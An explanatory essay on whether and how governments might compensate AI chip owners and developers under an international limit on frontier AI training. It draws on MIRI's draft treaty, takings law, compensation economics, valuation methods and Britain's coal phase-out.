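# Compensating or Co-opting the AI Industry in an International Agreement to Limit Frontier AI

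## What a limit on frontier AI would take from the industry

Under an international limit on frontier AI (the most capable models of the day), governments would cap or ban the training of models above a stated size or capability. No such limit is in force as of December 2026. A limit would make a lot of expensive property less useful, including AI chips, the data centers that house them and the contracts to rent them. Companies whose value depends on the next model being better than the last would also be worth less. The owners have money, lawyers and access to ministers, so they could block the agreement, or accept it and then spend years weakening it.

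Anyone who wants a limit on frontier AI needs a plan for the industry's owners. Governments could pay them, refuse to pay them, or offer something other than money, such as an exemption. But an offer good enough to win the industry's support may leave the limit with little effect.

### Chips, data centers and who holds them

Training creates or changes a model. Computers run the model on enormous amounts of text and other data, measure the error in its outputs, and adjust the billions of numbers inside it (its parameters) to reduce that error. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests, which doesn't change its parameters. Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. A frontier run takes more than a trillion trillion (10^24) of them.

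Both jobs run on AI chips, processors that carry out huge numbers of operations in parallel. The usual yardstick is Nvidia's H100, which performs about 990 trillion operations a second in a common 16-bit number format. Analysts convert other chips into "H100-equivalents" to add up stocks of different chips. The same chip can switch between training a model and serving it to customers, so a ban on large training runs would remove one of its uses but leave others.

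Most AI chips belong to a few very large technology companies, most of which rent computing to other firms. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Its data miss some owners, so the figure is approximate. Most model developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, rent the bulk of their computing, though Google and Meta have chips of their own. Chip makers, above all Nvidia, depend on new orders, and the banks and bondholders that lent money for data center construction expect to be repaid from the rent.

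These parties would lose different things. A cloud company could end up with stranded assets, which are assets that lose value before the end of their expected life because a rule or a market has changed. A developer that rents its chips has few to strand, but it would lose the model it has not built yet. Investors have already paid for a share of that model, and Anthropic was valued at $965 billion in June 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*). A chip maker would lose future sales, and a lender would lose money if its borrower's tenants stopped paying. Compensating only the owners of chips would do nothing for the developers that rent them, who have at least as much reason to oppose a limit.

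### A draft agreement with numbers in it

How much each of them loses depends on what the agreement forbids, and few proposals are specific enough to show this. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) is an exception, because it contains a full treaty text with commentary. It was published in November 2025 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit whose researchers expect artificial superintelligence, AI far smarter than humans at every mental task, to lead to human extinction if anyone builds it with present methods. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition of states, and a technical body would manage the details. The drafters describe their numbers as guesses and admit that the political will for such a treaty does not exist. It is still a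 good running example, because an owner could read it and work out what would happen to a particular building.

| Training run | What the draft would require |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | Nothing: developers need no approval |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Developers report all code and data beforehand, use only techniques on an approved list, and wait for written consent from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
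| Above 10^24 FLOP | Governments prohibit the run, unless the technical body grants a carve-out |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement, above 10^23 FLOP | Governments prohibit the run |

The draft sets a low ceiling for new models. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from the end of 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, three times the limit. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had already exceeded that limit by the middle of 2025. They deliberately set it below the frontier to leave a buffer against better algorithms. The draft would therefore be a good deal worse for a developer than a freeze, because the company could keep selling its existing models but would have to train any new one with less computing than it used years ago.

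The draft would also require any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents, a set of chips that cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be housed in a declared facility and open to inspectors. This rule would apply within 120 days of the agreement taking force. Sixteen H100s perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second. (Using 8-bit arithmetic doubles a chip's speed, but real training uses only about half of its capacity, so the two roughly cancel.) At that rate, a training run on an undeclared cluster of 16 H100s would reach the monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP in about a week and the prohibited threshold of 10^24 FLOP in about two years.

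By the same calculation, a data center with 100,000 H100-equivalents would reach 10^24 in under three hours. A company that built one to train frontier models would have no lawful training run large enough to keep it in use. Unless the company had an exemption or a long queue of small runs, it would have to find another use for the data center.

Governments would not have to take ownership of the chips or data centers. A large data center could stay where it is if inspectors could confirm that it ran only workloads the agreement still allows, such as inference on existing models. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips into a bigger facility and use them remotely, as many cloud customers already do.

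Ownership involves more than title, though, and the draft would restrict what owners could do with their chips. Anyone who wanted to move chips would have to give the technical body at least 14 days' notice and get its approval. A broken chip would count as a working one until officials certified its destruction, and nobody could salvage or resell the parts without permission, so owners would need approval to recover some of their losses on the secondhand market. Scher and colleagues also suggest that the American government might use eminent domain, its power to take private property for public purposes, to bring chips into declared facilities. The Takings Clause of the Constitution's Fifth Amendment would then oblige it to pay the owners. They list "costs on industry and financial markets" among the downsides of their plan.

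The draft would also prohibit research that advances AI toward superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify, because a cap on computing alone would become less effective each year as algorithms improve. On past trends, the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year, so a model that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take about 10^23 two years from now. The drafters estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, which makes a ban easier to enforce. But the ban would fall on the people and trade secrets that account for much of an AI developer's value, and there is no obvious way to price an idea that its owner may not pursue. Developers would also have to show foreign inspectors their training code and data for every run above 10^22 FLOP, and the drafters accept that secrets could leak that way.

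### Where politics stands in late 2026

No agreement that governments or companies have signed so far comes close to these terms. The closest thing to an offer from inside the industry is Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, which says the company would expect to slow down or pause temporarily if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Anthropic said this would require several well-funded labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions, a way for them to check on each other, and agreement on what triggers the pause, what ends it and who rules on disputes. It argued that one lab stopping alone would only change which lab leads.

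The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* pointed out at the time that none of that machinery existed and that no rival had taken up the idea. A promise to stop if everybody else stops commits a company to little while nobody can check whether the others have stopped. The timing is another reason to discount the offer. Nolan noted that it came a week after Anthropic filed confidentially to go public, and a few months after the company dropped its promise never to train a model without assurance in advance that its safety measures were adequate.

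It does show that a developer fears being overtaken. If a limit also held every rival in place, a leading company would give up growth but keep its position. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has made a hostile version of this point, accusing Anthropic of a "regulatory capture agenda" to slow its competitors. Anthropic rejects the charge. Whatever its motives, a leading firm might do quite well under a limit, and some designs for winning the industry over depend on that.

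The American government has instead opted for a voluntary pact. On September 29, 2026, six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, now under SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes a one-page document with "four layers of controls and auditing", a vague reference to future laws, and no force beyond what Trump called a moral one. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it "a start". Trump backed a rapid expansion of data centers at the same time, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), so a later limit would probably affect more property.

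The accord had no deadlines until December. By the end of that month, each company is to form a team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards are due by January 31, 2027. The pledges remain voluntary, and none of them caps the size of a training run. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

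The newest international text is the Paris Call of November 9, 2026. In the version published by the Government of the Netherlands, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), developers promise to disclose known risks, to support outside evaluation "where appropriate", and to build mechanisms that can shut a model down, even during training. The signers set no common risk limit that would oblige anyone to use those mechanisms. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA said the text lacks teeth.

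Diplomacy has so far dealt mainly with the firms that train models, and much less with the firms that own the machines or the people who financed them. The Government of the Netherlands lists nine governments and nine companies as signatories, but neither the United States nor China. Of the five companies that own most of the world's AI computing, only Microsoft signed in Paris, and only Google and Meta signed in Washington. Amazon and Oracle did not sign in either city.

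### Ways of dealing with the owners

Proposals for handling these owners come down to six approaches, which a real agreement could combine.

- Compensation gives money, or its equivalent, to those who lose by the rule, in proportion to their loss.
- Governments can instead bind the industry without paying it and leave the owners to carry the loss.
- Grandfathering exempts whatever existed before a cutoff date, or hands out future allowances according to a baseline, the level of holdings or output that each party had in the past.
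- Redirection keeps data centers running but moves them from frontier training to permitted workloads.
- A transition fund is a common pot that pays part of the cost of changing over, often the incremental cost, which is the extra expense of complying once savings come off.
- Co-optation gives firms a continuing interest in the rule, so that they gain from its survival.

MIRI's draft already relies on redirection, and its remark about eminent domain leaves compensation possible. The approaches differ most in where the burden falls. Taxpayers, or whoever else provides the money, fund compensation. An exemption requires no public spending, but it weakens the limit by allowing training runs that would otherwise be stopped.

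A limit on frontier AI is hollow if its exemptions let much of the restricted activity continue. The effect of any concession can be measured as the amount of restricted activity that would occur under the limit with the concession, minus the amount that would occur without it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that companies would carry out 100 runs a year of the kind the limit prohibits if there were no limit. A strict limit reduces that to 5, all of them cheating. With an exemption for existing data centers, the total is 40. The exemption accounts for 35 of those runs, while the other 5 are a failure of enforcement and should not count against it. Inference on approved models does not count either, however much of it there is, because the agreement never restricted it.

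The subtraction is valid only if the strict limit could have been adopted. If the industry would have blocked it, the choice was between 40 runs with the exemption and 100 with no limit, and the exemption was worth granting. Evaluating a concession therefore requires judging both how much restricted activity it lets through and whether the limit would have failed without it. The second is much harder to establish, since every lobbyist has a reason to say the limit would have failed.

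Two exemptions in MIRI's draft differ in how much they could weaken the limit. Existing models may go on answering requests, but developers could train them further only up to 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of the ceiling for new models, so this exemption allows no prohibited training. The technical body may also approve runs above 10^24 FLOP for purposes such as medicine or self-driving cars. How much that would weaken the limit depends on how often the body agrees and how many companies relabel their work as medical to qualify.

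## The case for paying owners for what they lose

The argument for paying owners in cash is mostly political, because owners have less reason to block a limit if they are fully compensated for their losses. Unlike an exemption, a payment doesn't permit any extra training runs, and its cost appears in a budget that voters can see.

### Why losers block reforms that would help everyone else

Suppose a rule costs five companies $10 billion each and gives 100 million people a benefit worth $1,000 each. The total benefit is twice the total loss, but the companies will hire lobbyists and most of the people won't, because each would rather let somebody else do the work. Fernandez and Rodrik (1991), in *Resistance to Reform*, cite this as the standard explanation for why good policies fail, and add another that holds even if nobody lobbies and everybody votes in their own interest.

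Fernandez and Rodrik's example, scaled here to 100 people, is a trade reform that would make 60 people better off by $200 each and 40 worse off by $200 each. The reform would be voted down even though most people would gain from it. Of the 100 people, 60 work in the industry that the reform would shrink. Only 20 of them would gain, by moving to the industry that grows, and nobody knows in advance which 20. Each of the 60 has a one-in-three chance of gaining $200 and a two-in-three chance of losing $200, for an average loss of about $67, so all 60 vote no. Because the reform fails, nobody finds out who would have gained. They point to Taiwan, South Korea, Chile and Turkey, where business opposed trade liberalization but became its staunchest defender once governments had imposed it.

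Guaranteed compensation would change the vote. The winners gain $12,000 in total and the losers lose $8,000, so a tax on the winners could cover every loss and still leave each winner about $67 ahead. Each of the 60 uncertain voters could then expect to gain about $22. Fernandez and Rodrik note that transfers would prevent this kind of blocking, but that economists usually rule them out as unavailable.

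AI companies face the same kind of uncertainty. Under a limit, a leading developer might keep its lead for years, or might find that nobody pays much for last year's model. A promise to cover its losses means it doesn't have to guess which will happen. Compensation is harder to fund than in the trade example, though, because trade reform makes some people richer and a government can tax them. The main benefit of a frontier limit is a lower risk of catastrophe, which produces no income to tax, so the money has to come from people whose incomes the limit hasn't raised.

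In *Political Losers as a Barrier to Economic Development* (2000), Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that groups block change mainly when it threatens their political power, which is a reason to doubt that money is enough. A group that loses only income can still use its power to claim a share of the gains later, but without that power it can't count on anyone's promise to look after it. They were writing about elites who resisted new technology, but the point also applies to companies that would have to give up a technology. A company that expects to build the most powerful technology in history stands to lose influence as well as revenue, and a payment for its chips wouldn't replace the lost influence.

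Another argument for compensation is fairness. The legal scholar Michael Trebilcock observes in *Dealing with Losers* (2014) that people who lose from a reform have often made investments that the earlier policy encouraged. Governments have spent years urging companies to build data centers, so the owners could fairly say that they did what governments asked. Trebilcock treats compensation as one of several ways to soften the change, along with exemptions and slow phase-ins.

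### Why neither side can trust the other

A government that promises to pay over several years may stop paying. In 2010 the US Congress promised to cover part of health insurers' losses on its new insurance exchanges, and later barred the government from spending the money. The insurers won more than $12 billion, but only after the Supreme Court ruled for them in 2020. An AI company would notice that it has the most bargaining power before it agrees to the limit.

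The government has the opposite worry, that a company will take the money and keep lobbying against the limit. In *The Closing Window*, a MIRI paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, Barnett (2026) expects AI companies to lobby against restraint, partly because their leaders believe in advanced AI and expect enormous personal rewards from it. A company paid up front for its full loss would gain a lot from repeal, since it would keep the money and get its business back. The government couldn't easily forbid the lobbying, because American courts would probably strike down a condition of payment that stopped a company from spending its own money on political speech.

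Three devices help, and they work best together. The government can pay only after inspectors certify that a cluster has run nothing but permitted work. It can put the whole sum in escrow at the start so that a later legislature can't withdraw it. And it can release the money in instalments that end if the limit ends, so that owners don't get a windfall from repeal.

Suppose the payment is $300 million in three yearly instalments, and inspectors would catch a prohibited run 80% of the time. Before the first instalment, a company that cheats has an expected loss of $240 million, because it would lose the full payment if caught. It is therefore better off obeying unless the run is worth more than that. The expected loss falls to $80 million when one instalment is left, and to zero after the last. A successful frontier model could be worth many billions, so instalments can't replace inspections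 and penalties. Instalments can deter cheating for a few years when the gain from it is modest, and may be more useful against lobbying than against cheating.

Escrow also creates a new point of dispute, because somebody has to sign the certificate. In MIRI's draft treaty, the United States and China could each veto the technical body's decisions. If either government were also paying the owners, it could save money by refusing to certify them. It would be better for an independent arbitrator to sign.

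### What the law would require

The political argument for paying owners matters mainly where the law does not already require payment. American law probably requires the government to pay for chips it seizes, but probably not for a ban on one use of chips that owners keep.

The case for compensation is clearest when a government seizes property. *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) concerned a program that required raisin growers to hand over part of their crop, nearly half of it in one year, to keep prices up. The Supreme Court held that the government must pay when it takes physical possession of movable goods, just as it must for land. Chips are movable goods, so a government that moved them to its own facility would owe their owners compensation. Reason (2026) made a similar argument about Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal to take half the stock of major AI firms, calling it obvious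 confiscation.

A frontier limit would let owners keep their chips but forbid one use of them. *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* (Musser, 2026) explains how courts handle such rules. They first ask whether the rule eliminates all economically beneficial use of the property, in which case the government must pay. A frontier limit wouldn't meet that test if owners could still sell inference from their clusters. Courts would then weigh three factors from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978): how much value the owner lost, whether the rule upset reasonable expectations behind the investment, and the character of the government's action.

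In *Penn Central* itself, New York refused to let the owner of Grand Central Terminal build an office tower on top of it. The owner still had a working station, and the Court awarded nothing. It cited earlier cases in which owners had lost 75% and 87.5% of their property's value without compensation. *Andrus v. Allard* (1979), a case about dealers in eagle feathers, is an even closer match for chips. A federal law let the dealers keep their feathers or give them away but not sell them, and the Court found no taking even though selling them was the dealers' business.

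Chip owners would do best on the expectations factor. A company that built a cluster in 2024, with the government's encouragement, had good reason to think it could train models there, and more reason than a company that builds one in 2027 after years of public debate about pauses. The third factor favors the government, because courts have long let it ban harmful uses of property without paying. *Per Se Non-Takings*, an article in the *Texas Law Review*, finds many situations in which courts reject claims for compensation outright, although it notes that the present Supreme Court increasingly sides with owners.

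A temporary limit is easier to defend against a landowner's claim for compensation than against a data center owner's. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), landowners around Lake Tahoe had gone 32 months without permission to build. The Supreme Court refused to treat this as an automatic taking, partly because land recovers its value when a ban ends, but suggested that a moratorium of more than a year might deserve special skepticism. Chips don't recover in the same way, because a 32-month ban would use up more than half of a five-year life and leave them out of date.

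Two parts of MIRI's draft would carry more legal risk than the training ban. One would make owners switch off any cluster whose activity inspectors couldn't verify, and the owners would then earn nothing from it. Judges disagree about whether the rule on total loss covers anything besides land, as Musser shows from a case over tobacco companies' formulas. The other would make developers reveal training code and data, and the Supreme Court has treated trade secrets as property since 1984. xAI already made this kind of argument when it sued California in December 2025 over a law requiring it to publish information about its training data. In March 2026 a federal court refused to block the law because xAI hadn't shown that the disclosures threatened any trade secrets. The company appealed.

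Musser advises giving companies a way to claim compensation, such as arbitration, even if the government expects to owe little. In the tobacco case, an appeals court struck down an entire Massachusetts statute because it had no such mechanism. Musser's advice seems good for a limit on frontier AI too. A claims process costs little if the claims fail, and it makes it less likely that one successful lawsuit voids the whole law.

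Foreign owners can also seek compensation under investment treaties, many of which let a company take a foreign government to arbitration if it expropriates an investment or treats it unfairly. In 2019 the Netherlands passed a law that bans burning coal for electricity from 2030. Two German companies, RWE and Uniper, had opened coal plants there only a few years earlier, and in 2021 both brought claims under the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects foreign investments in energy. RWE asked for about €1.4 billion.

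Neither claim reached a ruling on the merits. Uniper agreed to drop its case as a condition of a German government rescue in 2022. RWE withdrew after Germany's highest civil court held in 2023 that EU law doesn't allow this kind of arbitration between an EU investor and an EU state. By then, a Dutch court had rejected both companies' claims under domestic law, finding that they could have seen the ban coming and had until 2030 to adapt.

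The coal cases therefore don't settle whether a ban on one use amounts to expropriation. An American company with a data center outside the EU wouldn't face the obstacle that stopped RWE. It could also complain about the lack of notice, since the training ban in MIRI's draft has no phase-in, while the Dutch plants got ten years. But the United States and China have no investment treaty with each other, and the countries that join a frontier limit could agree to bar such claims among themselves.

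### How much to pay

How the owner's loss is valued can matter more than the decision to pay. Suppose a cluster cost $1 billion and is two years into a five-year life. It would earn $300 million a year after running costs for the remaining three years, and under the limit it could still earn 60% of that, or $180 million, from permitted work. At a discount rate of 10%, the three years of income are worth $746 million today without the limit and $448 million with it. The owner keeps the cluster, so any fair payment has to deduct that $448 million.

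| Basis | Value before the limit | Payment after deducting what the owner keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase cost | $1,000 million | $552 million |
| Depreciated book value (three-fifths of cost) | $600 million | $152 million |
| Market value (what a buyer would pay for the income) | $746 million | $298 million |
| Lost profit, including $250 million a year from a model not yet trained | $1,368 million | $920 million |

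The highest payment for the same machines is six times the lowest. Purchase cost is easy to check against an invoice, but paying it would compensate the owner for two years of use it has already had. Book value depends on an accounting choice: an owner that assumed a six-year life would report $667 million instead of $600 million. A developer would want to be paid for lost profit, which is nearly impossible to audit because it depends on a forecast about a model that doesn't exist.

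The fall in market value is the best of the four measures. It makes up for the owner's loss on the cluster, and American courts generally use market value when the government takes property, without adding lost business profits. But if investors already expect a limit, prices will have dropped before anyone measures them, and if there is a bubble, taxpayers will pay inflated prices. The result also depends heavily on the 60%. At 90% the payment would be about $75 million, and at 20% about $597 million. Owners would therefore have an incentive to claim that their chips are useful only for training. And if every owner moved to permitted work at once, rents for that work could fall, so the share estimated beforehand could prove too high.

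### Letting owners name the price

A reverse auction, in which sellers compete to offer the lowest price, avoids some of this guesswork. The government would announce how much capacity it wanted to withdraw from frontier training, owners would bid the payment they'd accept, and the government would take the lowest bids until it reached its target. Germany used auctions of this kind to close hard coal plants.

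Suppose the government wants to withdraw 100,000 H100-equivalents, and four owners with 50,000 each would accept $2,000, $4,000, $7,000 and $12,000 per chip. The first two win. If the government pays each winner its own bid, the total is $300 million if they bid honestly. But they wouldn't, because an owner who would accept $2,000 gains by asking for $3,900. The government could instead pay both winners the lowest rejected bid, $7,000, for a total of $700 million. An owner with a single lot to sell would then do best by bidding honestly, because its bid determines whether it wins but not how much it is paid.

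Auctions are harder to run for AI computing because it has few large owners. With five companies holding most of the chips, bidders could guess each other's offers or agree on a price, and a sizeable target might be impossible to reach without the biggest of them. A government could set a maximum price and announce that any remaining owners will have to stop later for less, or for nothing, but this only works if owners believe it. Auctions suit a limit that comes in gradually, where the government has to decide who stops first. If a treaty banned all large training runs on the same day, every owner would have to stop, and there would be nothing to bid for.

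### What AI proposals say about payment

The existing proposals barely address this. None of the fifteen articles of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires anyone to pay owners for lost training income. The American and Chinese governments would fund the coalition's regular budget, but the text doesn't provide for a compensation fund. Payment appears mainly in an appendix on how to find chips. Governments could buy chips and place them in monitored facilities, or offer incentives such as subsidized electricity to owners who keep their chips but move them there. They could also buy broken chips at a reduced price to prevent secret repairs.

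Scher and colleagues rate these programs as very useful for rounding up clusters of about 100 H100-equivalents or fewer and somewhat useful at about 1,000, but give them no rating for domestic use at 10,000 and above. That makes sense if the aim is to find hardware, since a few dozen chips at a university are easier to hide than a Microsoft data center. But the draft includes no money for the largest owners, who are the ones with the power to stop a treaty. This is close to the reverse of what the theory of blocking implies.

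In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, an earlier MIRI report, Scher and Thiergart (2024) also focus on small owners, suggesting tax incentives or help with infrastructure for universities and startups that move their chips into large data centers. Cheap access to public computing could also help, because these groups would then not need to own chips. Scher and Thiergart concede that centralizing chips early may not be politically feasible. Barnett recommends tracking chips, keeping their supply chain concentrated and investing in ways to monitor them, but he does not include payment to owners. He would instead ease the burden of restraint by letting existing models keep running.

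The draft's commentary does discuss paying researchers. It cites the American program that hired German rocket engineers after the Second World War, and the International Science and Technology Center, which has kept former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful work since 1994. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff. Paying each of them $1 million a year to work on something else would cost $5 billion a year, the price of five of the clusters in the example above.

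## The case for binding the industry without paying it

Scher and colleagues offer the largest chip owners no money in their draft treaty, and there is a serious argument for that choice. A company that spends billions on machines for dangerous work is betting that governments will continue to allow it. If they don't, the company should bear the loss, as it would if customers stopped buying.

### Why a promise of relief leads to too much building

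Louis Kaplow, a legal scholar at Harvard, gave this view its standard form in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions* (1986). He argued that uncertainty about future laws is much like the other uncertainties a business faces. Nobody compensates a company when its product goes out of fashion, and the prospect of that loss makes the company careful about how much to invest. If the government covers losses from a change in the law, the company has no reason to take care.

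Suppose a company can build a cluster for $100 million, and there is a 20% chance that governments will ban large training runs soon afterwards. The cluster's income would be worth $115 million without a ban, but only $20 million with one, because the cluster could then do only permitted work.

| | Profit if there is no ban (80%) | Profit if there is a ban (20%) | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
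| No compensation | $15 million | −$80 million | −$4 million |
| Full compensation ($95 million) | $15 million | $15 million | $15 million |

Without compensation, the company rightly doesn't build the cluster, because it would lose $4 million on average. Compensation shifts an average cost of $19 million (20% of $95 million) to taxpayers, which turns the company's expected loss into an expected profit of $15 million. The company therefore builds, even though the cluster is no more productive than before. These figures leave out any harm the training itself might do.

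Private insurance wouldn't have the same effect, because an insurer would charge at least $19 million for the same cover and the project would again lose $4 million. Kaplow (2003), in *Transition Policy*, compares the problem to building on a flood plain, where people build too much if they expect the government to pay for flood damage. Large corporations may not need insurance, since their shareholders can spread their money across many companies.

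The argument is weaker for chips that companies already own, because refusing to pay for a cluster built in 2024 can't undo the decision to build it. A refusal affects investment only if companies expect it beforehand, and Kaplow warns that a government that keeps granting relief after promising none will lose its credibility. The argument also assumes that the ban is a good idea. Anyone who thinks frontier training is safe has no reason to accept the conclusion, because discouraging investment in something harmless only does harm.

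Kaplow also doubts the political case for buying off opponents. Payments can help bad reforms pass as well as good ones, and governments may pay only the losers with influence. Industries would also lobby harder for favorable rules if they expected a payment when the rules ended. But he admits that he hasn't studied government behavior in depth, and his doubts don't show how to pass a limit that the industry can block.

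### Who should carry the risk

The moral argument is that whoever creates a risk should bear the cost of controlling it. Environmental lawyers call this the polluter-pays principle, which the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, adopted in 1972. Compensating companies for a limit on frontier AI would reverse the principle, because the people exposed to the danger would be paying the companies creating it to stop.

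AI companies don't carry the full risk of a catastrophe, though they could answer that they haven't caused one and that governments encouraged them to build. According to Nolan (*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026), Anthropic told investors that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The public would then bear much of the loss. Chakravorti (*Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, 2026) complains that the company said little about risks to everyone else.

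The filing also bears on whether investors could claim that a limit surprised them. On October 26, Anthropic submitted its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which American companies must file before first selling shares to the public. Its risk section is more than four times as long as the one Meta published before going public (Mills 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). Anthropic warns that models could develop faster than its safety measures, which could make "regulatory intervention" more likely and hurt the business (Ortutay 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). It also warns that future rules could limit where it deploys its models (Zhou 2026, *The China Clause*).

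Investors have already seen the government restrict an AI company's products. In June 2026 the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, and the company took both offline. David Linthicum, a cloud computing analyst, said in *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) that anyone investing in these companies should have expected the government to step in.

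Warnings like these would weaken a claim that a limit upset an investor's reasonable expectations, one of the factors American courts weigh. But they don't prove that the share price already reflects the risk. If investors saw a 20% chance of a limit that would halve a company's value, they should pay 10% less for its shares, but nobody can separate that discount from everything else that moves the price. Lawyers also list every risk they can think of to protect the company from lawsuits, and a general warning about regulation is much less specific than a forecast that governments will ban large training runs.

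### Notice instead of cash

A government that won't pay the owners of AI chips can still give them time. Companies write off these chips over about five or six years, so a ban that starts a few years after its announcement lets them earn back much of what they spent.

The $1 billion cluster discussed earlier, two years into a five-year life, would lose $120 million of income in each year that a limit applied. At the same 10% discount rate, the loss shrinks quickly as the owner gets more notice of the limit.

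| Notice before the ban starts | Owner's loss, valued at the announcement |
|---|---|
| None | $298 million |
| One year | $189 million |
| Two years | $90 million |
| Three years | Nothing |

Three years' notice is worth as much to this owner as a $298 million payment. An owner with a brand-new cluster would still lose about $157 million, because two years of the cluster's life would fall after the ban.

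American cities have used notice in this way since the early days of zoning. When a city rezones a neighborhood, some previously lawful businesses no longer fit the rules. Under a practice called amortization, the city can let such a business stay for a fixed period, long enough to recover its investment, and then close it without payment. Such compromises had a political purpose, since demanding immediate compliance might have doomed zoning before it got started (Owens 1991).

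*Methods of Determining Amortization Periods for Non-Conforming Uses* (Collins 2000) discusses the leading cases, including *City of Los Angeles v. Gage* (1954), in which a plumbing supply business had to leave a residential area within five years. Moving would cost it about $5,000, or 0.5% of its sales over those years, and the court found the period reasonable. The American Planning Association's *The Elimination of Nonconforming Signs* quotes the court's observation that the owner had a local monopoly in the meantime, since no competitor could move in. Chip owners could gain in the same way if a limit blocked new clusters immediately but let existing ones operate for a few more years.

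A Dallas lead smelter is a closer comparison to a data center. Its owner had invested $3 million in the plant, which had a 14-year life for tax purposes. The city counted depreciation from the zoning change ten years earlier, which left about $857,000 to recover. At an assumed return of 15% a year, recovering that amount would take a little under seven years. The city allowed six, and in 1987 a Texas court accepted the calculation.

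These are small sums, and the precedent gets weaker as the investment gets bigger. Collins reports that cities have mostly used amortization against signs, sheds and other cheap structures, and that only 27 of 489 cities in one survey had used it. Congress prohibited it for billboards along federal highways in 1978, so their owners had to be paid in cash. Some states reject amortization outright. The Supreme Court of Pennsylvania held in *PA Northwestern Distributors, Inc. v. Zoning Hearing Board* (1991) that it took property without compensation. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Advisory Opinion 162* (2015) similarly concluded that letting a use continue for a while doesn't compensate for the loss of the right.

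### The price of delay

Giving developers advance notice of a ban costs the government nothing, but they can continue the restricted training until the ban starts. During a three-year notice period, a data center with 100,000 H100-equivalents could carry out more than 9,000 training runs of 10^24 FLOP each. If algorithmic efficiency kept tripling every year, a given amount of computing at the end of the period would achieve as much as 27 times that amount at the beginning. Developers would have a strong incentive to finish their largest runs before the deadline, and the resulting models would still exist after the ban began.

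This is why, for a harmful product, Kaplow ranks delay below exempting existing producers, and exemption below cash, if all three give owners the same relief. Cash stops the harm at once, whereas a delay lets it continue and also lets new investors in before the deadline. He would rather give no relief at all, but a government that is going to give some anyway can't use his argument to justify choosing delay over payment.

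He suggests that partial restrictions imposed immediately often work better than delayed ones, because the first steps of a reform tend to bring the largest benefits. Governments could, for example, ban training runs above 10^26 FLOP immediately, then lower the ceiling to 10^25 after a year and 10^24 after two. That would stop the largest runs first and give owners of smaller clusters time to adjust.

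The tolerable delay depends on the kind of harm. Pollution mostly builds up ton by ton, so another year of burning coal adds roughly another year's damage. But if a single training run could produce a catastrophic model, three years' notice might lose the whole benefit of the limit. Zoning law makes a similar distinction. Owens notes that a city can order a factory to stop discharging toxic waste at once, even if the factory has to close.

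### How Britain closed its coal plants

Britain is the main example of a country that closed a large industry, coal power, without paying the owners to close. Coal supplied 65% of its electricity in 1990. Its last coal plant, Ratcliffe-on-Soar, shut on September 30, 2024.

The first half of the decline had little to do with any plan to end coal. Carbon Brief's *How the UK became the first G7 country to phase out coal* describes a "dash for gas" in the 1990s, when newly privatized power companies built gas plants because they were cleaner and cheaper. Coal's share fell to 32% by 2000, but the decline then stalled for more than a decade.

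Governments restarted the decline of British coal power by raising the cost of burning coal. European air pollution rules that took effect in 2008 required old plants either to fit expensive controls or to run for a limited number of hours and close by 2015. Many chose to close. In 2009 British ministers ruled out new coal plants unless they captured their carbon, and in 2013 Parliament reinforced this by limiting new plants' emissions to 450 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, about half of what an ordinary coal plant emits.

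The government also introduced carbon price support in 2013, a tax on power plants' emissions on top of the European permit price. The tax rose from about £5 a ton to £18 by 2015. At £18, it added about £16 to the cost of a megawatt-hour from coal and about £7 to one from gas, so gas plants could undercut coal plants more often. Coal's share of electricity fell from nearly 40% in 2012 to 22% in 2015 and 9% in 2016.

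The government set an end date for coal power after most of this had happened. Amber Rudd, the energy secretary, announced in late 2015 that coal power should end by 2025, and the government later moved the deadline to October 2024. Carbon pricing had already badly weakened coal by the time the government confirmed the policy, according to the Powering Past Coal Alliance's *UK government policy ushers coal towards retirement*. The owners had nine years' notice, and many of them would have closed their plants anyway.

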